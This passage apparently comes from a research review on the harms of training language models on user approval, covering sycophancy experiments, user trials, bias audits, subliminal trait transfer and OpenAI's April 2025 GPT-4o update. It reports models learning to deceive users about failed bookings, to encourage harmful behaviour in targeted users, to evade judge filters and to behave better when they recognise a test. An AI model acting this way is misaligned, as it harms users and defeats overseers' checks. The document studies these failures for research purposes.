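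Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests, namely the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues' study and a common test for toxic language, but these did no better. Scores often didn't change even for models trained entirely on exploitable ratings, and models trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model. The tests use quiz questions, samples of work to comment on and unfinished sentences, so they contain nothing that would identify a susceptible user or prompt a discussion of an addiction.

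### Attempts to prevent it

The researchers first mixed in examples from two published sets of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the training data, the therapy model was almost as harmful as without them, but its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved. A developer who added such data as a precaution and then relied on the tests would have become more confident in a model that still encouraged addicts.

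They also had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a short instruction, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting.

In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful replies, and the remaining examples were at worst borderline. The model still learned to write openly harmful replies consistently. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. GPT-4o-mini could see the error messages and had been told that hiding them from the user was deceptive. It still let many of these conversations through, because a question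 about the weather in New York doesn't look deceptive.

So giving the judge more information removed the crude lie but left a subtler way to earn the same rating. The judge still gave higher ratings to any reply that avoided admitting the failure, and a filter can block only the kinds of avoidance it can detect.

Showing the judge the model's reasoning may not help much either. When the researchers let a trained therapy model write down its thoughts before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. They hadn't trained it on written reasoning, so the change in its reasoning was a side effect of training on replies. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its reply, but a judge who believed it would see a sympathetic excuse for the harmful encouragement.

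### From these experiments to deployed models

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their situations are unrealistic, since real booking tools usually work and smoking for the first time doesn't reliably lead to kinder ratings. Their users were language models prompted to react in certain ways, so the ratings don't measure what share of real people would reward harmful encouragement. Testing this on real users would mean repeatedly giving vulnerable people a chatbot that might be getting more dangerous. The researchers claim only that if some users do rate this way and the model can recognise them, ordinary training is enough to make it exploit them.

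Paid judges offer less opportunity for this because the model normally knows nothing about the person who will rate its output. It can only learn faults that get past judges in general, such as writing a wrong program that passes simple tests. Chandna and colleagues emphasise the same difference. They doubt that the reading test reveals much about training on paid judges' votes, but accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that training on user feedback has already had this effect in production. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the GPT-4o update of April 2025 as its example of sycophancy.

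Sycophancy can have causes other than training on approval. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes models trained to adopt a warmer tone, without votes as the target. Their errors rose by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. A developer who chose a warm tone for its own sake might therefore get some of the same faults. To show that votes are responsible, researchers need a comparison that changes only the training signal, like the control run on true correctness.

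The experiments also differ in how training affected correctness, probably because the model and the reward had different information available in each. In the repaired reading test, the model could find the right answer in the passage and the reward model could check quotations against the passage, so answering correctly was a practical way to score well. In the booking conversations, no honest reply could produce a booking, and users disliked the best honest option, which was to report the error. More training on the same ratings would have made the reading model more accurate and the booking model more evasive.

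These experiments don't show how often deployed systems behave this way, because the researchers decided how often the difficult situations arose. A booking tool that failed once in a hundred attempts would give a model far fewer occasions to lie than one that always failed. But the result with 2% of users suggests that making failures rare wouldn't be enough to remove the incentive to lie, since a model that can recognise a failed booking can learn to lie about those bookings and remain honest about the rest. The experiments also used models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and a single main source of reward, while current developers train much larger models on a mixture of votes, rubrics and automatic checks.

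## Trials that follow people after they have rated an answer

In the training experiments, simulated users gave high ratings to advice that would have harmed a real person, but no real person took the advice. To learn how highly rated advice affects people, researchers have to record both their ratings and what happens to them afterwards. The usual method is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which version of an AI each person gets. If the groups are large, a clear difference between them afterwards probably comes from the AI rather than from differences in who chose to use it.

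A developer who uses ratings to choose between two versions of an assistant needs to know whether the higher-rated version also helps people more. Training on the ratings makes the assistant worse if that version harms people, and more pleasant but no more beneficial if both versions have the same effect.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read one reply, which either defended the behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, people talked with a version of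 GPT-4o for eight turns about a real conflict from their past.

The participants then rated the response's quality. They also rated how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how the averages changed when the AI took the user's side.

| Experiment | People | Rated quality | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
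|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +9% | +62% | −28% |
| One reply, labelled as human or AI | 801 | +15% | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +9% | +25% | −10% |

Every time ratings were higher, willingness to repair was lower. The participants' letters to the other person show the same effect. 75% of people who had received the critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those the AI had sided with.

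Training can amplify even a 9% difference in rated quality. In the live chats, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. So if we randomly picked one person who had talked to each version, the person with the supportive version would give the higher rating about 59% of the time. Suppose votes between the two kinds of reply also split 59 to 41. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the exact solution for RLHF would multiply the odds of taking the user's side by about 38. A model that took the user's side half the time before training would then do so 97% of the time.

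In the second experiment, ratings also changed for a reason unrelated to the reply's effect. Telling people that a human had written the reply raised its rated quality by 0.64 points, compared with 0.90 points when the reply took the user's side. But attributing the reply to a human had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

Whether these results amount to harm depends partly on who was at fault. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due. Nobody ruled on the real conflicts, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured intentions in the same sitting and didn't check whether anybody later made peace.

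In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that they instructed one version of GPT-4o in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the gap may therefore come from the second version pushing people to apologise, whether or not they should. The researchers did not include a neutral version because they had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Even so, a developer choosing between these two versions by their ratings would still favour the one that left people less willing to make amends.

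### Three weeks with an agreeable adviser

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral version in a longer trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI talked to it every other day for three weeks about topics such as relationships, careers and personal habits.

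After their conversations, people who had talked with the sycophantic AI felt better and more understood than those who had talked with the neutral one. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contacts, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. With a gap of this size, a random person from the sycophantic group would report lower satisfaction than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people, and the researchers found no difference in intellectual humility or in how well people felt that others understood them.

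Ratings and effects differ here too, though less strongly than in the quarrels. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the fall in satisfaction needs a trial designed to confirm it. Their explanation is that an AI that always seems to understand raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People in the neutral group felt better understood by others than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction.

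Ibrahim and colleagues also had 1,099 people each discuss a conflict once with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. The sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, so this doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues. But it makes it more likely that the critical AI in Cheng and colleagues' study produced part of the gap they found.

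In another experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. A developer who recorded only their choices might conclude that the sycophantic AI gave the best advice.

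### A month with a warm or a cold model

Warmth is different from agreeing with people, and its effects may take longer to appear. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's warmth by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, expressed emotion and showed a friend's interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

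The first five results below are in points on 0-to-100 scales. The health results are in standard deviations and compare people at the end of the month, adjusting for how they were at the start.

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
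| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00, no clear difference |
| Social health | +0.04, no clear difference |

People liked the warm versions more, but their health ended up about the same as with the other versions. The estimate for emotional health has a margin of error of ±0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but very small average effects. Unlike the ratings in the quarrels, these were uninformative about people's later health.

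Ratings also depended on what participants were asked. When they rated helpfulness instead of appeal, they saw no difference between warm and cold, which matches the health results. But asking whether a reply was useful doesn't reliably separate pleasure from benefit. People in the quarrel experiments rated the sycophantic replies as better in quality, and those in the three-week trial rated the sycophantic AI as more helpful.

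In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and gradually took to the cold ones. A developer who judged by the first session would still have picked the version that people preferred a month later, but would have greatly overestimated how much they preferred it. The gap was closing by about 0.36 points per session. At that rate it would have disappeared after about a dozen more sessions, but the trial ended before then.

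People's attachment did not fade in the same way. Their sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and faster with the warm versions, even though they felt less and less understood. Ratings, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth. A developer who tuned warmth to maximise ratings would therefore end up near the level that creates the most attachment. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the unmodified Llama model to that level.

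Averages could also stay the same while a small group got worse, wanting the conversations more but liking them less. The researchers classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they grew sadder about conversations ending while liking them less. Compared with cold versions, warm versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people, and one for every 11 among those who discussed personal matters. These cases are trends in questionnaire answers, not diagnoses, and the researchers tested only for an increase, which is an easier test to pass.

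At first, people found conversations about personal matters more likeable and engaging than those about politics, but after a month, those who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with another 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. Relative to this group, the people who discussed politics had improved, while those who discussed personal matters had not. The researchers therefore suspect that the personal conversations failed to help more than that they did harm, though people weren't randomly assigned between the two trials. People also rated the personal conversations as less helpful over the whole month, so this rating, unlike the early ones, was consistent with the health result.

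### Advice that people followed

Most users who ask for advice want it to change something in their lives, and a later interview can show whether it did. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies or interests. The researchers questioned everyone before and after the conversation, and again two to three weeks later.

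By the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group. People's stated intentions straight after the conversation predicted whether they followed the advice. Their ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable it was did not clearly improve the prediction. People followed advice on high-stakes matters about as often as other advice.

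The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other aspects of life into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, the score was 0.09 lower among people who had discussed a problem than among those who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, it was 0.02 lower, with a margin of error from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any lasting difference was small. Both groups talked to an AI, so the comparison can't show whether the advice was better than no conversation or than a talk with a friend.

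At the follow-up, the researchers also asked whether the advice had made people feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The difference was just as large in the hobby group, so it is not clear evidence that the advice worked. The well-being scores show a similar pattern. People who followed advice about a problem improved by 0.11 more than those who ignored it, compared with 0.17 in the hobby group.

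The hobby group shows that users who sought help with a problem would have been about as satisfied, and their lives would have improved about as much, after a chat about gardening. A developer who surveyed only the users who sought help would see the satisfaction and improvement but not this comparison. Motivated people may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better a few weeks later. The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to follow the advice, so they can't tell whether following it helped or whether motivation explains both. Satisfaction measured weeks later still has the advantage of hindsight, but by itself it can't show what would have happened without the advice.

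### Where ratings and benefits agree

In one part of the same trial, people's opinions and their well-being changed in the same direction. Half the people who discussed a problem got a version of GPT-4o that had their personal details, including their answers to questions about the problem. They followed its advice slightly more often than the other half did (77.7% compared with 73.6%). In this group, following the advice was also more strongly associated with feeling helped. At the follow-up, their well-being was 0.05 higher than that of people whose AI lacked the details.

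A developer would hope for this result, because the extra information plausibly lets the AI give more suitable advice. But the benefit was small, and personalised advice still did no better than the hobby conversations. In the month-long trial, giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had no clear effect on ratings or health. Luettgau and colleagues also waited until people had tried the advice before asking whether they felt helped, so a developer can learn little from the agreement about ratings given on the spot.

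A purpose-built product may do more good than a general assistant. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among people with the app. Their positive feelings also improved, while negative feelings such as anxiety and anger did not change measurably more than in the control group. The analysis counted everyone assigned to the app, including those who rarely used it, so the keenest users could not make it look better than it was. AI help can therefore produce a benefit over a few months, despite the flat results for general chatbots. To find out whether ratings could identify that benefit, researchers would have to compare users' ratings of the app with their ratings of an equally pleasant one that did nothing for loneliness.

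### Time spent as a measure of approval

Developers also treat use as a sign of approval, since people tend to return to what they like. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers varied whether people used text or voice and what they talked about, then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

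People who used ChatGPT for longer had worse results on these measures, and the heaviest users showed more signs of dependence. A developer who treated time spent as approval would have seen higher approval from people with worse well-being. But the researchers did not decide how long each person used ChatGPT. People who were already lonely also had worse results, and loneliness could as easily lead to heavy use as result from it.

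Phang and colleagues assigned people to voice or text at random, and found that voice went with better well-being once they allowed for time spent. This result needs some care because the mode itself may affect how long people talk. If voice led only the loneliest people into long conversations, for example, comparing long voice users with long text users would mean comparing different kinds of people, which randomisation should prevent.

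### Who gives the rating, and when

Even an honest rating of the same conversation depends on what the person wanted beforehand. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a human or AI partner, told them which they had, and gave them five minutes to exchange messages. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6. The analysis covered 529 people who talked to an AI and 415 who talked to another participant.

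People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had asked for an AI. A company that collects ratings from its own users mostly hears from people who chose its product, so it may overestimate how well the same replies would help someone who turned to the AI because no friend was available.

Talking to the AI also made people more willing to choose it again, including those who had wanted a human. In the 981-person ChatGPT trial, Shi and colleagues similarly found that people's preferences shifted from humans towards AI over the 28 days, but only when the conversations were personal. This resembles the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, in which a system changes the preferences its user later judges it by. A higher rating in week four than in week one could mean that the replies improved or that the user came to prefer talking to an AI.

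Familiarity has a similar influence. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some of the models had information about the user from earlier conversations or a questionnaire, and others had none. Repeated exposure affected how competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, more than whether the model had this information. A developer comparing a new version with an old one should therefore make sure that raters have used both for about the same amount of time, because otherwise the comparison may measure familiarity.

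### What a few weeks cannot show

The effects of important advice often take longer to appear than any of these trials lasted. Someone who leaves a job on an AI's advice may still be working out their notice three weeks later, and the value of repairing a friendship may emerge over years. Luettgau and colleagues could record that people had acted and how they felt soon afterwards, but not whether the decision was good. Mood questionnaires can also be a poor measure of good advice, because someone who takes on a difficult conversation or a hard course of study may feel worse for a month and be glad of it later.

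Researchers also have to protect their participants, so the AI in a trial is safer than one a company might release. Akbulut and colleagues noticed in a pilot that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, and they changed its instructions before the main trial. Luettgau and colleagues used a second model to block harmful advice, which appeared in about 0.09% of replies. Cheng and colleagues focused on fairly low-stakes conflicts. These precautions are right, but because of them the trials provide little evidence about people in a crisis or about the worst replies a deployed model gives. A trial of about 2,000 people from the general population could also miss a severe effect on one person in a thousand.

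Participants who are paid to attend every session keep talking to an AI they have stopped enjoying, whereas an ordinary user can leave. This keeps dissatisfied people in the data, which helps the researchers, but it makes the trials a poor guide to how much people would use each version by choice.

Most of the trials also vary the AI's behaviour over whole conversations, while per-output training requires knowing which reply to reward. Only the imagined quarrels in Cheng and colleagues' work isolate the effect of one reply, and the researchers could detect it because they asked about the same quarrel minutes later. Tracing a lasting effect on well-being to one reply would be far harder. Suppose a month of warm conversation contains 200 replies that contribute equally to a total change in emotional health of 0.05 standard deviations. Each reply then accounts for 0.00025 standard deviations.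 A trial would need about 250 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that at the 5% significance level. Researchers can measure the effect of a month's policy with a few thousand people, but they can't use the result to score individual replies.

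## Tests for properties that show only across many outputs

Even a perfect judge of single outputs would miss some faults, because those faults exist only across a set of outputs. Suppose a chatbot advises one job applicant to ask for $90,000 and another with the same record but a different name to ask for $85,000. Both figures may be reasonable, so a judge who reads either reply alone has no reason to object. To find the difference, a tester has to suspect it, decide which outputs to compare, and collect enough of them to rule out chance.

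### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

A judge can recognise a rare failure when they see it and still know little about how often it happens. If a model fails on a share p of its outputs, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the n outputs contain no failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

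A thousand clean outputs therefore leave room for a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at a million replies a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need three million clean outputs.

The rule assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only a share c of failures, the limit rises to 3/(cn). At the 44% catch rate of the experts in the EduPanel study, the limit is almost 7 failures per 1,000 outputs when the judge finds none in a sample of 1,000.

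The limit is also an average over all users, so it can hide failures concentrated on a few, as with Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information out of each test prompt. A model's replies vary between attempts, so it may comply with a prompt it has already refused a hundred times. The researchers call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They mostly calculated it from the probabilities the model gives to particular harmful text, which lets them measure tiny risks without waiting for a failure.

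A few prompts with high elicitation probabilities often account for most of the danger, and a larger deployment will include worse ones. Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only one prompt in n has a higher elicitation probability. Drawing on extreme value statistics, Jones and colleagues assume that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. They estimate the curve from the ten highest values in the test set and extend it to larger n.

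In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halved when the number of prompts grew tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A developer who tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failure, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would probably include one that causes the failure at least a tenth of the time.

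The researchers tested this on prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts, gave forecasts that were too low more than twice as often.

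Small risks can also add up, even when no single prompt is bad. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

A factor of ten is a large error for a launch decision, though an estimate with that error is still more informative than a clean test result. The method also requires the developer to name the behaviour in advance and to test with prompts like those users will send. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of prompt changes, as it would if attackers adapted to the model.

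### Treating similar people differently

Researchers test for unequal treatment by sending a model prompts that differ only in the person's name or stated group. The method comes from studies in which researchers sent employers fictitious job applications under different names.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used it on five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They took 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and paired each profile with 40 names that suggested different races and genders. The models rated the profiles, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four. The researchers made 40,726 requests in total.

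None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons showed a difference after correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, 36 tests at the 5% level would give nearly two false alarms on average. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants. The gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.5 points against Black applicants to 0.2 points in their favour.

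The margin is so narrow because each profile appeared under every name. If the 600 shortlisting decisions for each racial group had concerned unrelated applicants, the margin would have been nearly six points either way.

Pairing alone doesn't rule out other causes, such as the order in which candidates are listed. When the models ranked candidates, those listed first gained about 0.11 places, which was comparable to or larger than any demographic effect on the rankings. If White candidates had always been listed first, this effect could have been mistaken for racial bias.

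Models also change their answers for trivial reasons. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded a sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. Without the second figure, the first would look like serious gender bias. Changes that consistently favor one group are better evidence of bias, because random changes help and harm each group about equally. The researchers used the same approach to find a clear gender bias in how models inferred people's occupations from short biographies.

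A test that finds no difference is useful only if it could have detected one that matters. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave cases of patients in pain to 24 configurations of 17 models. None of 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For ratings of pain, the study could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale. For opioid prescriptions, an earlier part of the study couldn't exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points, which would be a grave injustice if they existed. The share of responses that gave the same White male reference patient the high opioid dose also ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

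Names are only one sign of a person's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names with dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million requests for advice. On average, the advice usually differed little between Black and White users when the cue was a name or an earlier conversation, but often differed when it was dialect or an explicit label. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the difference depended on the cue. Vohra and Ravikiran used only names, so their result doesn't show how the same models would treat an applicant who wrote in a dialect.

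### Good answers that are all alike

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give nearly the same answer every time, as in the earlier example of the novelists who all received the same name for a heroine. They had 25 models each write 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests. They then converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

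For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the replies had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Asking a second model for an alternative may therefore add little variety.

Per-output training could contribute to this. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and found that reward models agreed less with people when the replies were of similar quality. Suppose a model chooses equally among ten equally good metaphors for time, but the reward model scores "time is a river" 0.3 higher than the rest. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the exact solution for RLHF multiplies the odds of that metaphor by 20, so the model uses it 69% of the time instead of 10%. Jiang and colleagues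 did not establish the cause, and shared training data could also make models converge.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object to how the earlier study measured sameness. That study used unrelated replies as its baseline, and these had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. But two replies to the same request share a subject and usually a style, even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared replies with different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the earlier study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, though much less than the earlier baseline suggested.

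Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly and found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models used a river. This is strong evidence of concentration, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study shows how often they would today. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

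### Traits carried by training data

Developers often train one model on text written by another, after filtering out bad examples. A filter that checks one example at a time can miss a trait present only in the dataset as a whole. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else and train a "student" model on the rest. The student never receives the instruction about the animal, but after training it may name that animal as its favourite more often. In one of Nief and colleagues' more successful runs, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

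A perfect judge would approve each of these lists, because each properly answers the request. The trait passes through slight differences in which numbers the teacher chooses. For example, a teacher might write the digit 7 in 10.5% of places instead of 10%. A list of ten three-digit numbers would then contain an average of 3.15 sevens instead of 3. Across 10,000 lists there would be 1,500 extra sevens, about nine times the typical chance variation. A developer could detect the surplus by comparing the dataset with the model's ordinary numbers, but the surplus wouldn't reveal any connection to wolves.

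In the original experiments, the trait generally passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same pretrained base model. One proposed explanation is that training a model to write certain numbers also makes certain unrelated words more likely, and these links differ between models. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer between different small models, including models from two separate families, so a shared base model may not always be necessary.

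The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, but not when they trained the whole model. It also mostly disappeared when they removed or changed the standing instructions that the student had seen in training. However, *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which training the whole student did pass on a trait. That experiment used steering, which directly adjusts a model's internal activity.

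Ordinary prose can carry traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased text, and strict checks removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was about something else and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Nothing in the meaning of either kind of text would justify filtering it out. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that harmful traits can transfer too, namely a backdoor (behaviour that a particular input triggers) and a tendency to hack in an agent task, though the results depended heavily on the exact set-up.

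Filtering examples one by one still removes openly harmful text. A developer who wants to exclude hidden traits also has to record which model wrote the data, test that model for unwanted traits, and test the student model after training. Some researchers examine whole datasets instead. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) mentions one method of looking for hidden signals in a model's average internal response to a dataset.

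### Choosing what to test

A test across many outputs measures only what its designers thought of, while a judge reading a single reply can object to a fault that nobody expected. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Testing every possibility isn't practical. Ten groups of people form 45 pairs, and testing each pair with four kinds of cue on 20 tasks takes 3,600 comparisons. At the 5% significance level, about 180 would look like bias by chance. Dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons prevents nearly all of these false alarms, but each comparison then needs about 3.4 times as many outputs for the same chance of finding a real difference.

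The model may also recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the candidates identical records, models asked about the purpose of the request described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass this version and still discriminate in use. When the candidates' qualifications also varied, the models volunteered this description only 2% of the time. But varying the qualifications adds noise, so the test needs more data. Vohra and Ravikiran had to add 12,000 candidate placements to reduce the margin of error in their hiring rankings from about 0.17 places to 0.05.

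## Evidence from deployed systems

Real users bring problems that testers haven't thought of, so records of real use can reveal faults that planned tests miss. These records are harder to interpret than experiments because the developer can't choose who uses the system or who rates it, and several things often change at once.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's model by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. This was sensible to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

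Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably added to the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can cause a failure when combined. Suppose the existing reward puts an honest reply 0.4 ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.15. The starting model writes the two equally often, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1. Under the exact RLHF solution, 1.8% of replies are flattering before the changes, 8% with any one of them, 27% with any two, and 62% with all three. A developer who tested each change separately would see at most 8%, and only if the tests measured flattery.

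OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but hadn't made it an explicit part of hands-on testing. Some expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the measurements and launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well.

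The A/B test may have been a sound experiment, since OpenAI wanted to know whether users liked the new version and they did. A larger test with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident of this. People can like a reply that does them no good, as Cheng and colleagues found when an AI took people's side in quarrels. The expert testers had spent a long time with the model, so they were more likely to notice a tendency across many replies.

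OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Besides flattering users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

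OpenAI didn't report training a version of GPT-4o with every change in the update except the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it isn't clear how much the ratings contributed to the model's sycophancy. Williams and colleagues' experiments make it plausible that user ratings alone could make a model sycophantic, but in GPT-4o they were one signal among several.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

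OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch.

Under this rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. Whether the rule is good in general depends on how often testers doubt updates that turn out to be fine. For example, if one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about all the bad ones and a third of the others, three quarters of the launches they block would be harmless. OpenAI's account covers only a case in which the doubts proved right, so it can't show how many false alarms to expect.

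OpenAI also promised to change how it uses ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reports that OpenAI had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. Neither statement gives the weights or explains how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction.

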